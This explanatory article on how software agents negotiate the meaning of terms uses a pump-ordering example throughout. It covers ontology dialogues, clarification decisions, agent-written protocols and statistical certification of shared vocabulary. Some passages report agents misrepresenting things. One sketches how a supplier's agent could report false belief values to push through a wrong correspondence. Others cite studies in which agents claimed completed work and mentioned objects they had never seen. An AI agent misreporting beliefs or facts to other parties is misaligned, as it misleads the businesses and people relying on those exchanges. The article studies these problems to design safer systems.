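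The buyer's agent could begin by naming the concept Pump. The supplier's agent looks for a similar name in its own ontology and proposes PumpSet as a match. The buyer's agent asks for evidence, and the supplier's agent discloses a fact, for example that a PumpSet has a flow rate. If the buyer's ontology has a similar fact about Pump, the two facts form a matching pair. The agents continue until both have enough evidence to accept the match or run out of facts they are willing to share. Each agent uses its own measure of similarity, so neither has to trust the other's judgement.

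Santos, Tamma and colleagues, in *A Dialogue Protocol to Support Meaning Negotiation*, work through an example with this score for n matching pairs:

score = average similarity × (1 − 1 / (2(n + 1)))

The second factor is 3/4 for one pair, 5/6 for two and 7/8 for three, so more evidence of the same quality raises the score. In the example, both agents require a score of at least 0.55. One agent finds a single pair with a similarity of 0.66, which scores 0.495, so it asks for another fact. With two pairs, it scores the match at about 0.57 and proposes it. The other agent measures similarity differently and gets about 0.53 for the same two pairs, so it asks the first agent for more evidence. One more fact raises its score to 0.551, and the agents agree after 11 messages.

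A formula like this can give more weight to the number of pairs than to their relevance. Three pairs with an average similarity of 0.63 pass the test, but two pairs with an average of 0.64 fail it. The agents might find that Pump and PumpSet both have a flow rate, a weight and a price, and stop before learning that a PumpSet includes a motor, which is the fact that matters. The design assumes that the agents are truthful and provide the needed information, but an honest supplier's agent cannot tell which fact the buyer would consider important. Santos and colleagues support the design with worked examples and formal properties, but they do not test how often its agreements are correct.

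### Negotiating repairs

When two agents keep their ontologies private, each can check the alignment against its own ontology but not against both together. Payne and Tamma point out that both agents' checks can succeed even though the merged ontology contains classes that cannot have any members.

*Limiting logical violations in ontology alignment through negotiation* extends the Correspondence Inclusion Dialogue so that agents can propose repairs during the dialogue. An agent that receives a proposed correspondence provisionally combines it with its own ontology and the correspondences accepted so far. If the result would change the hierarchy of its ontology, the agent can propose weakening or removing a correspondence. The other agent may accept or reject this repair.

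The 2016 talk by Payne and Tamma includes a worked case, which carries over to the pumps. In the supplier's ontology, every PumpSet is a Product. The agents have already accepted that the buyer's Pump is equivalent to the supplier's Product, with a joint belief of 0.55. The buyer's agent now proposes that Pump is also equivalent to PumpSet, with a joint belief of about 0.59:

```
PumpSet ⊑ Product              (supplier's ontology)
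Pump    ≡ Product              (already accepted, 0.55)
Pump    ≡ PumpSet              (proposed, 0.59)
therefore  Product ⊑ PumpSet   (everything the supplier sells is a pump set)
```

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of". The supplier's agent can derive this false conclusion without seeing any more of the buyer's ontology. It then proposes weakening the correspondence that has the lower joint belief, so that Pump is only a kind of Product. This change removes the false conclusion, and the buyer's agent learns only one fact about how the supplier's terms relate.

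The repair leaves the false equivalence between Pump and PumpSet in place, because it violates nothing in the supplier's hierarchy.

*Limiting logical violations in ontology alignment through negotiation* reports experiments in which letting agents reject or weaken correspondences left fewer logical violations without making the alignments less effective. The University of Liverpool told a national research assessment that the method eliminates fewer correspondences than an earlier repair technique that worked on complete ontologies.

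### Learning from the task when agents cannot discuss meaning

In all these designs, the agents share a language for talking about correspondences, even if their ontologies differ. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) removes that assumption. Its agents know only the rules of the task, and they learn what each other's words mean by checking whether each message fits those rules. In the main example, an English-speaking customer orders drinks from an Italian-speaking waiter. Both know that the waiter first asks what the customer wants, and that a request for beer leads to a question about its size.

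A task consists of the possible messages, a set of rules about them and a maximum length for the conversation. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another. For the pump order, a rule could state that no message may report an arrival until another has reported the dispatch:

before(dispatched, arrived) = ¬arrived U dispatched

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Each agent has the same rules in its own vocabulary.

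For every foreign word v it receives, an agent keeps a weight ω(v, w) for each of its own words w. The weights for v add up to 1 and show how strongly the agent believes in each interpretation. When v arrives, the agent chooses the word with the highest weight among those that the rules allow at that point and that it has not already used for another foreign word. It then adjusts the weights:

```
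w is possible now:    ω(v, w) ← ω(v, w) + r · ω(v, w)
w is impossible now:  ω(v, w) ← ω(v, w) − r · ω(v, w)
then rescale, so that the weights for v add up to 1
```

The researchers set r, which controls the size of the reward or punishment, to 0.3 for this simple method. To save computation, the agent leaves alone any word whose weight is below that of the interpretation it chose.

Suppose the supplier's agent sends the status code ST-20, which could mean "dispatched", "arrived" or "invoiced". In one order, ST-20 is the first status message. The rules exclude "arrived" at that point but allow an invoice at any time. In another order, the buyer pays after arrival, so the rules also exclude "invoiced". ST-20 again comes first:

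| | dispatched | arrived | invoiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any order | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the first order | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| After the second order | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The agent now favours the right meaning, although nobody has explained the code. Repeating the first kind of order would not have taught it the difference between "dispatched" and "invoiced", because the rules for that kind of order treat the two alike when they come first. To learn a whole vocabulary, an agent therefore needs a variety of tasks whose rules together distinguish every word.

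The simple method can lower the weight of a correct reading. Suppose the waiter has misread "water" as wine, and the customer then asks for beer. A rule forbids ordering both wine and beer, so the correct reading of "beer" looks impossible, and the waiter lowers its weight. In a more refined method, the agent considers which rule the message broke. If the rule concerns two of the other agent's words, either reading may be at fault, so the agent lowers both weights. It lowers each in proportion to its confidence in the other reading, so the less certain reading loses more. If the rule concerns a single word, such as a limit on how often it can occur, the reading must be wrong and its weight drops to zero.

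Chocron and Schorlemmer compared the two methods on vocabularies of ten words. They counted how many interactions the agents needed to reach an F-score of 0.8:

| Rules in the task | Simple method | Reasoning method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not within 200 | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
| 10 | 101 | 57 |
| 12 | 47 | 33 |

Extra rules speed up learning because they exclude more interpretations of each message. Reasoning about the broken rule helps most when there are few rules, since the agent then has to learn more from each message.

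An F-score of 0.8 is still modest for placing orders. It means about eight words out of ten are correct, so the receiver would fully understand only a third of messages of four random words. The agents learn more slowly as they improve, because they learn mostly from mistakes and make fewer of them. Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest a training phase before any real business. They also found that the agents could start from an imperfect alignment, such as a matcher's output, and repair it through interaction.

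The data limit how far these figures apply. The researchers found no existing data sets, so they generated the tasks at random and repeated each experiment ten times. Real tasks have more regular rules, which could make learning either easier or harder. The researchers also gave both agents vocabularies of the same size, in which every word had exactly one counterpart. The pump order does not meet this condition, because the buyer's "pump" covers two of the supplier's terms. With 80 words, checking the rules took so long that the researchers could not run enough repetitions.

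Another approach uses examples that both agents know. In *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023), a teacher agent explains what it is looking for by showing one relevant and one irrelevant item at a time. The student agent, which has a different database, returns all the items it now considers relevant. Only the teacher learns how good this answer was, so the student cannot improve by guessing without understanding the teacher. In experiments on conference databases, the agents came to understand each other after a few exchanges. The examples that seemed most informative were also more likely to mean different things to the two agents, whose data were incomplete in different ways.

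The buyer's agent could use this approach if the companies had past orders in common. It could show the other agent one order that reached the site on 5 March and another that left the warehouse that day, then ask for all deliveries on 5 March. For companies that have never traded, the shared items would have to come from another source, such as a public catalogue, but a catalogue of pumps contains no delivery dates.

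### Which assumptions hold for language-model agents

The methods depend on different things being in place before the agents meet:

| Method | What the agents must share | What each must trust the other to do | Contact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation | An ontology language, a repository of candidates and the provider's ontology | Argue sincerely | One exchange |
| Correspondence Inclusion Dialogue | The rules of the dialogue | Report its beliefs accurately | One exchange, with candidates from elsewhere |
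| Dialogue about evidence | The rules of the dialogue and similar names | State true and relevant facts | One exchange |
| Learning from the task | The rules of the task | Follow them and not break off early | Dozens of interactions |

Laera and colleagues assume that every agent has an ontology in OWL. Most language-model agents have none, but they can discuss meaning in English. A supplier's agent can explain in one sentence that by "delivery date" it means the day of dispatch, and the buyer's agent can understand this without a repository or a ranking of grounds. Such agents will therefore rarely face the situation that Chocron and Schorlemmer study, in which agents share no language.

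The order of messages is still useful evidence, because agents can agree in English without settling what a term means, as when both confirm that the delivery date is "the day of delivery". A status message that arrives in an impossible order shows a misunderstanding, whatever the agents told each other. The learning procedure suits language models less well because it assumes that each agent uses the same word for the same thing in every task, while a language model may write "shipped", "sent" or "on its way" for one event. Fixed message fields would keep the wording consistent.

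The Correspondence Inclusion Dialogue requires each agent to keep its degrees of belief fixed for the whole exchange. A language model can state a degree of belief when asked, but it may give a different one after the other agent objects, and the number may be a poor guide to how often the model is right. Ordinary code would therefore have to store the beliefs, calculate the averages and decide what to disclose. This also protects confidentiality better. Code that releases only one pair of terms and a number cannot reveal the rest of the warehouse manual, whereas a language model with the manual in its context may quote from it when the other agent asks for a justification.

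These methods assume that agents are honest, which is their least safe assumption in a market, and using language models does not make it safer. Suppose the supplier wants the date to mean dispatch. In the dialogue above, its agent could report a belief of 1.0 in the match between the two deliveryDate terms and 0 in the match with arrivalDate. The joint beliefs would then be 0.95 and 0.25, and the buyer's agent would follow the rules and accept the false correspondence. The procedure gives it no way to check the reported beliefs. An agent can obstruct an argument just as easily by choosing a ranking that defeats every inconvenient ground. These methods are therefore better suited to companies that both gain from getting the order right, or to agents inside one organisation.

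Repeated contact is a reasonable assumption for a buyer that orders pumps every month, but not for one that buys once from a supplier it found in a directory. Even regular partners benefit only if the correspondences they agree on are kept. A language model does not normally change its weights after a conversation, so its deployer has to save the correspondences and load them for the next order. The saved alignment also needs a date and a version for each side, because either company's usage may change.

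## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse when a message is unclear

A saved alignment covers only the terms that two companies have already discussed, so an agent will still receive messages it could read in more than one way. It can act on the most likely reading, ask what the message means, or refuse. An agent that asked about everything would be safe but useless, because its principal could place the order faster by hand.

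### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent's preferred reading of a message is right with probability p, acting on a wrong reading costs L, and asking costs q. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p)L. If the answer always settles the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > q

In a simplified example with illustrative figures, suppose the probability p that the agent's reading is right is 0.97, and the cost q of asking is 5 euros. If an error would cost 4,000 euros, the expected loss from acting is 120 euros, so the agent should ask. If an error would cost 100 euros, the expected loss is 3 euros, so it should act. The break-even point is an error costing about 167 euros. The agent is equally sure of its reading in both cases, so any fixed confidence threshold would give the wrong result in one of them.

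*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. The value of a question is the expected result of the agent's best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of its best action now. The agent picks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops asking when no question is worth its penalty. This version also assigns no value to useless questions. If the supplier's agent asks whether "delivery on 5 March" is correct, the buyer's agent will agree under either reading, so the answer won't help the supplier's agent decide what to do. Asking whether the pumps must be at the buyer's site on 5 March would show which reading the buyer's agent means.

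The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the model itself estimated all the probabilities, and the method is limited to questions with a fixed set of answers.

Refusal needs a fuller table of costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets one out for robots that receive instructions in words:

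| Robot's action | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Let p now be the probability that the instruction is clear, and take the losses from the table. If the only alternative is that the instruction is ambiguous, executing has an expected loss of 5(1 − p) and asking has an expected loss of p, so the robot should execute only when p is above 5/6. It should never refuse just because an instruction is ambiguous. If the alternative is that the instruction is unsafe, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, which raises the threshold for executing to 18/19, or about 95 per cent. The robot should then refuse when p is below 2/5.

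Derner's "unsafe" category includes instructions from people not entitled to give them, so it is relevant to the pump order. A supplier's agent needs much more confidence to proceed when the doubt is about whether an order is "authorised" than when it is about which gate the lorry should use.

In tests with three small models, Derner's method had an average cost of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The method carried over only partly to two other robot domains and an external benchmark, where its cost was significantly lower in 19 of 36 comparisons and never significantly higher. It also needs eleven model outputs per decision instead of one.

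### Autonomy, irreversible actions and overconfidence

The cost of an error depends heavily on how soon somebody notices it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore distinguishes final actions from those that the user can still correct. If someone catches an error in time with probability d, a timely correction costs F and an uncaught error costs U, then

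L = dF + (1 − d)U

Suppose a wrong delivery date costs 50 euros to fix before the lorry leaves and 4,000 euros once a crew is idle. If a clerk reviews each shipment and catches 90 per cent of these errors, L is 445 euros. If the company removes the clerk and gives the agent full control, L is 4,000 euros, about nine times as much for the same misreading. An autonomous agent may take further steps before anyone looks, such as booking a lorry and sending an invoice, and each step adds to U. Making an action irreversible has the same effect as removing the clerk, because noticing the error no longer helps.

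The rule gives bad results when the agent overestimates p. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether they would succeed at their tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. With q at 5 and L at 20, such an agent would expect to lose 4.60 by acting, which is less than q, so it would act even though its true expected loss is 15.60. These predictions concerned whole tasks, so an agent's confidence in its reading of one message may be more or less accurate.

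The pump order is a harder case because the supplier's agent never considers that arrival, rather than dispatch, might be meant. Its p is therefore close to 1, not the 97 per cent of an agent that had weighed both meanings, and under the rule it acts whatever the stakes.

Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent's confidence at each step against the task's final outcome, so that the agent can decide whether to continue, verify or hand over to a person. This requires many tasks with known outcomes, and a company that buys pumps once a month collects few. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking the model to look for bugs rather than whether its work was good. Developers could similarly ask an agent to look for a second plausible meaning of each important field.

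Telling the model how serious errors are is less reliable than having ordinary code apply the rule for when to act, ask or refuse. Derner cites earlier experiments in which stated penalties barely changed how often models abstained, or changed it much less than they should have. The safer design also includes a short list of fields, such as dates, prices and authority, that the agent must check however confident it is.

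### A semantic layer that queries unresolved fields

Fleming and colleagues want the protocol itself to force such checks. They propose two layers above HTTP and number them 8 and 9, continuing the traditional seven-layer model of computer networks. Layer 8 covers the structure, purpose and order of messages, much of which A2A and MCP already provide. Layer 9, the semantic layer, deals with meaning in three steps:

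1. The agents agree on a context, a machine-readable definition of the tasks and terms in a domain. One agent lists the contexts it supports, the other selects one, and the first confirms the choice. The context's identifier includes a version number, as in `urn:contexts:travel:v2.1`, so both agents use the same edition.
2. The semantic layer grounds the message by tying its contents to fields in the context. A request to fly from LAX to New York next Tuesday supplies an origin and a date, but the destination field needs one airport and New York has several.
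3. The layer sends a formal query about each unresolved field, so that the receiving model does not have to guess. The agents can add the agreed meaning to the context for later use.

The proposal has a fourth part, in which large groups of agents vote on shared decisions, but the researchers did not test it.

A context for the pump trade could require separate fields for arrival and dispatch. The buyer's message gives only a "delivery date", 5 March, so the layer would have to ask which field it belongs in. If the context had just one field, deliveryDate, the date would fit and the layer would not ask.

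The experiment compared three ways of handling unclear requests. In the first, the model guessed and had no chance to ask. In the second, it decided for itself whether to ask a question in ordinary language. In the third, it marked each field as grounded, ambiguous or missing, and the layer queried the unresolved ones. The researchers ran all three with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's smaller Gemma on two datasets. AmbigNQ has 1,172 factual questions with several valid readings and 830 with only one. The flight-booking part of SGD, a collection of task dialogues, provided 57 ambiguous requests and 273 others. These are the percentages of correct results on the ambiguous items:

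| Dataset | Model | Guessing | Free-form question | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| AmbigNQ | Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| SGD flights | Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| SGD flights | Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

The largest gains, from 0 to 72 per cent and from 16 to 88 per cent, are over guessing. Compared with a model that could ask freely, the layer added between 5 and 13 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet on flights, the difference was about three requests out of 57. The layer had a clearer advantage there in the number of model calls, needing one per ambiguous request while free-form clarification needed about three.

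The call counts also show that free-form questions did little on AmbigNQ because the models were poor at choosing when to ask. Claude Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question, which suggests that it asked for clarification only about one time in ten. Gemma averaged 1.31 calls on ambiguous questions and 1.24 on unambiguous ones, so ambiguity had little effect on whether it asked.

The researchers then removed the schema, including its list of candidate values, but kept the rest of the procedure. On a sample of 300 AmbigNQ questions, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51 to 35 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent it got by guessing. On flights, its accuracy stayed at 72 per cent. Fleming and colleagues' explanation is that anyone can see that a request leaves out the airline, but recognising that a question has two valid readings takes knowledge of the subject.

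In the pump order, information about the motor is missing, as in the flights example, and an agent that generally looks for gaps could notice this. The delivery date is more like the questions in AmbigNQ. Nothing is missing, but the date can be read in two ways, and the agent would ask which was meant only if its schema listed both.

The experiment's conditions were favourable. A program that had the right interpretation answered every question correctly, whereas a buyer's agent may not know what its own purchasing department means. The experiment also left out attackers, who could supply a false context or a misleading answer. The researchers ran each test once and did not check statistical significance, and the flight data covered a single service with one field of fixed options.

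### Agents that mistake their own convention for the natural one

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must cooperate without earlier contact or agreement. Its main test is a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share every gain and loss. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can signal to Bob without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, give up 5 points to remove the wall so that he sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and gain half a point.

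The light would work perfectly whether it meant "cat" or "dog", but the players have no way to agree on one meaning. The act-or-ask rule fits this game well. A wrong guess leaves the players 20 points worse off than a right one, and without a convention p is 0.5, so the expected loss from signalling is 10 points. Removing the wall takes away only 5 points and guarantees a total of 5. Signalling makes sense only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read the light as she intends.

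In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning had an inherent advantage but still used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as "dog" and called this "the natural convention", so they lost 10 points. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the guaranteed 5 points, though each pair played only ten games.

The researchers then gave both players a short written rule. It told them to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. They tested the rule on pairs of identical models, in the original game and in a ten-round version that gave the players time to develop a convention:

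| Game | Model | Score without rule | Score with rule | Failures without rule | Failures with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| One round | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten rounds | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |

The rule eliminated failures in both games. In the longer game, however, the players lost much of their score because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and never developed a convention. A buyer and supplier who trade every month would make the same mistake if their agents asked about the delivery date each time and never saved the answer.

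Better models did not reliably solve the problem. The small Qwen3-14B removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the animal more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Using the same model on both sides did not reliably help either. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal in about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent, but the copies had no consistent convention to rely on.

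What seems natural can also depend on the language. Agents that wrote their strategies as code often matched words in alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German.

Real agents usually have an easier way to check than removing a wall. But the supplier's agent will not look for one if it treats "delivery date means dispatch" as the obvious reading, as GPT-5.2 did with "light on means dog". The researchers' rule suggests that if another company could just as reasonably use the word for a different event, the message should name the event.

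### When talking makes cooperation worse

Letting agents talk does not guarantee that they exchange useful information. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) placed two agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, in a simulated house. They started in different rooms and each knew only what it had seen. Some tasks needed both agents, because only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects. The researchers compared silent agents with agents that gave up an action to send a message and agents that could send messages for free. They counted a conflict whenever both agents chose the same action on the same object. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results on 80 tasks were:

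| Communication | Tasks completed | Decisions in conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Each message costs an action | 53% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

The trade-off also appeared with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Across the three models, messages that used up an action reduced conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points and task success by 5 to 37 points. Success did not recover when messages used no actions, so the lost actions do not explain the drop.

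Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. Between 60 and 69 per cent of the objects the agents mentioned were ones that neither had seen at the time. When sending a message used up an action, only 59 of 511 mentions were of an object that the sender had seen and the receiver had not. In one task, both agents came to believe they had finished the work when they had completed none of it.

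The measurements show that false content and failure occurred together, but not how much of the failure the false content caused. Silent agents may also have benefited from duplicating each other's work, because one could succeed where the other failed. All three models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

The result still shows that the act-or-ask rule depends on answers being true. If the supplier's agent doesn't check the warehouse system and wrongly says that the pumps will arrive on 5 March, the buyer has spent effort asking and is more confident in an error. An agent should give the source of its answer or say that it doesn't know.

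### Agents that write their own protocols

If two agents keep asking the same questions, they can write the answers into a protocol. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, which lets language-model agents do this without a programmer. The agents begin in natural language. If a type of request becomes frequent, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what they mean. Each agent can then write a program that handles its side, so later exchanges need no language model. If the program fails, the agents go back to natural language.

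Each document's identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the text. Two agents with the same hash have exactly the same document, and no central authority has to issue identifiers. Other agents can download and reuse the document.

In a demonstration, one agent needed weather forecasts from another. They agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and that a reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating the protocol and writing the programs cost $0.043. An exchange in natural language cost $0.020, so the protocol paid for itself after about two uses. In a network of 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in natural language. These are 2024 prices for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B.

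The figures measure cost, not how often the agents agreed on meanings. A buyer and supplier could write a document that defines the delivery date as the day of arrival, which would settle the question for every later order. If the document just says "delivery date", a matching hash proves only that both have the same ambiguous text. Their programs would then repeat any misunderstanding on every order, with no language model involved that might detect it.

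Later tests cover only parts of this idea. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2025) compared Agora with three other protocols as a way to carry messages. Agora had the slowest average response, at 13.14 seconds against 9.66 for the fastest. After some agents crashed, it kept 81 per cent of its earlier rate of finding answers, while A2A kept 99 per cent. It supported all five security features tested. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) compares the overhead of setting up a connection between agents, but leaves out Agora-style live negotiation, which it names as the most interesting case still to measure.

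*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) reports the closest test to the pump order. Two agents from different organisations negotiated a compact notation, then used it to bargain over a purchase with five terms. The test did not use Agora's software, and the agents did not replace the language model with code. In the main comparison, between small models from OpenAI and Google, the agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 dialogues but reached a deal in only 9.

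A third of the tasks were designed to have no acceptable deal, so a breakdown was the right result. On the tasks that did have one, talks broke down in 78 per cent of the dialogues with a negotiated notation, compared with 51 per cent in plain English. The negotiated sessions cost about half as much, mainly because they ended sooner. Lee used small models with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones would probably reach more deals. Even so, his results show that agents can easily agree on a format and still fail at the task it was for.

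### Which actions a person should confirm

Some doubts are beyond both agents. The supplier's agent can ask whether order 4471 is authorised, but if the buyer's agent only knows that the budget is set aside, it will answer yes in good faith. A person should confirm an action when it is hard to reverse, when it commits the principal to a large payment or a new obligation, or when the agents' answers leave an important term unsettled. For the pump order, that could mean:

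| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Requesting a catalogue or a price | Act |
| Reserving stock that the supplier can release for free | Act, and record the assumed meaning of the terms |
| Booking a lorry for a date with two possible readings | Ask the other agent whether the date means arrival or dispatch |
| Placing a binding order for 80,000 euros or accepting new contract terms | Get a person's confirmation |
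| Receiving an order from someone with no authority to buy | Refuse |

The wording of the request matters as much as the decision to send it. A manager who sees "Approve order 4471, delivery date 5 March?" will probably make the same assumption as the buyer's agent and approve. A better request includes the consequences of approval: 200 pumps without motors will leave the supplier's warehouse on 5 March and reach the site about four days later, at a total cost of 99,600 euros. The manager can then see that the date and the price are wrong.

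Each request also takes a person's time and attention. Dong and colleagues count this burden against asking, but as a fixed amount per question. This leaves out that people who receive too many requests will probably stop reading them. If c is the chance that the person notices an error, a confirmation is worth c(1 − p)L.

Suppose a manager who gets three requests a week notices 90 per cent of errors, but one who gets sixty a day notices only 10 per cent. With p at 0.97, confirming an action where an error would cost 400 euros is worth 10.80 euros to the first manager's company and 1.20 to the second's. If each request costs 5 euros, the second company loses money on it. The many small requests also reduce the value of confirming an action where an error would cost 4,000 euros, from 108 euros to 12. These figures are invented, but they show how unnecessary requests can make important ones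 less effective.

A company can reduce the number of questions its agent asks by having it ask what a term means instead of asking about each order. In the earlier example, a question was not worth 5 euros when an error would cost 100, because the expected loss was only 3 euros. If the same misreading would go unnoticed through twelve monthly orders, the expected loss is 36 euros. It is then worth asking once what "delivery date" means, provided the agent saves the answer.

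## Testing whether two agents use a term in the same way

Asking what a term means helps only if the answer can be read in only one way. Suppose the supplier's agent explains that an order is authorised once "the buyer has approved it", meaning that a manager has signed it. The buyer's agent agrees, but it treats a reserved budget as approval. The difference shows when both agents classify an order with a reserved budget and no manager's signature, because only the buyer's agent will call it authorised.

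In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine tied the meaning of a sentence for a speaker to the observable situations that would prompt the speaker to assent or dissent. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues built a certification procedure that tests software agents in this way, so neither agent has to reveal its ontology or define anything.

### The certification procedure

1. Both agents see the same event, such as the record of an order. For each term, each agent answers with assent, dissent or neutral.
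2. A program counts the contradictions, which are events where one agent assents and the other dissents.
3. From this count, the program computes an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, the rate that an unlimited number of similar events would show.
4. The term enters a shared "core" vocabulary if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold and both agents took a side often enough. The second condition is a minimum coverage.
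5. The agents then use only core terms in decisions that matter. The researchers call this core-guarded reasoning.

A public ledger records the tests so that outsiders can check them. Two companies would probably want to test with invented orders, since real ones would show their prices to anyone who reads the ledger.

The coverage condition excludes terms on which the agents almost never both take a side, but it can still miss contradictions. With a minimum coverage of 80 per cent, an agent can stay neutral on up to a fifth of the events, and an honest but cautious agent will do so on the hardest ones, where a contradiction is most likely. Someone should read the neutral cases before trusting the count.

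### Working out the bound for "authorised"

Suppose the two agents have judged 52 orders and never contradicted each other about "authorised". The observed contradiction rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error is useless here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the formula gives a margin of zero whenever every result is the same, so five comparisons would look as conclusive as five hundred.

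Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson bound instead. For k contradictions in n comparisons, with p̂ = k/n, the upper bound is

```
U = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) + z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

The constant z sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for a one-sided bound at 95 per cent. With no contradictions, the formula shrinks to z²/(n + z²). For a threshold of 0.05, the results are:

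```
no contradictions    n = 51:  U = 0.0504   fails
                     n = 52:  U = 0.0495   passes
one contradiction    n = 86:  U = 0.0504   fails
                     n = 87:  U = 0.0499   passes
```

So "authorised" needs 52 comparisons if the agents never contradict each other, and 87 if they do so once.

The Wilson bound is an approximation; the exact alternative, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the binomial distribution directly. If the true contradiction rate were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no contradiction in n comparisons would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59.

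| Contradictions | Comparisons needed, Wilson | Comparisons needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |

Statisticians disagree about which interval to prefer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests of language models and call the exact interval too wide in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. But both works cover two-sided intervals, and certification depends on only one side. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott compared one-sided bounds for samples of 30. The exact bound always met its stated confidence level but was often more conservative than necessary. Wilson's upper bound also tended to be conservative when the true rate was low, but approximate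 methods can fall below their stated level at particular rates.

Anyone who stops at the smallest sample that passes will hit one of these dips. A term with a true contradiction rate of exactly 5 per cent gets through 52 comparisons without a contradiction 6.9 per cent of the time (0.95⁵²), rather than the intended 5 per cent. Seven more comparisons close that gap, which is little extra work when 80,000 euros depend on the term.

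The tester also has to fix the number of comparisons in advance. Suppose a company tests 52 cases and, if one of them produces a contradiction, continues to 87 in the hope of passing then. This gives the same bad term a second chance and raises its probability of passing to about 10 per cent. With the exact numbers, 59 and then 93, the probability is still about 7.5 per cent.

Small tests can also reject good terms. A term with a true contradiction rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 comparisons without a contradiction. A test with 153 comparisons that allows up to three contradictions would pass the same term 93 per cent of the time and protect just as well against bad terms.

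### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues ran simulations with a vocabulary of six terms, varying how far the two agents' meanings diverged. Using only the core terms instead of the full vocabulary reduced the disagreement rate from 7.4 to 2.1 per cent under moderate drift, and from 40.7 to 1.8 per cent under high divergence.

The second result looks better only because the agents, with almost no terms left to use, rarely disagreed. On average, only 0.2 of the six terms survived, so at least four runs in five must have ended with no certified term. This is still the right outcome for agents that mean different things, since not communicating is better than falsely appearing to agree, but it leaves them unable to arrange pump deliveries.

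The researchers then tried the procedure on their two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They wrote 300 content-moderation cases, used 120 for certification and set the threshold at 0.06. Of the six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0 and 2 per cent. On 50 new cases, disagreement fell from 5.3 per cent with all six terms to 2.6 per cent with these two.

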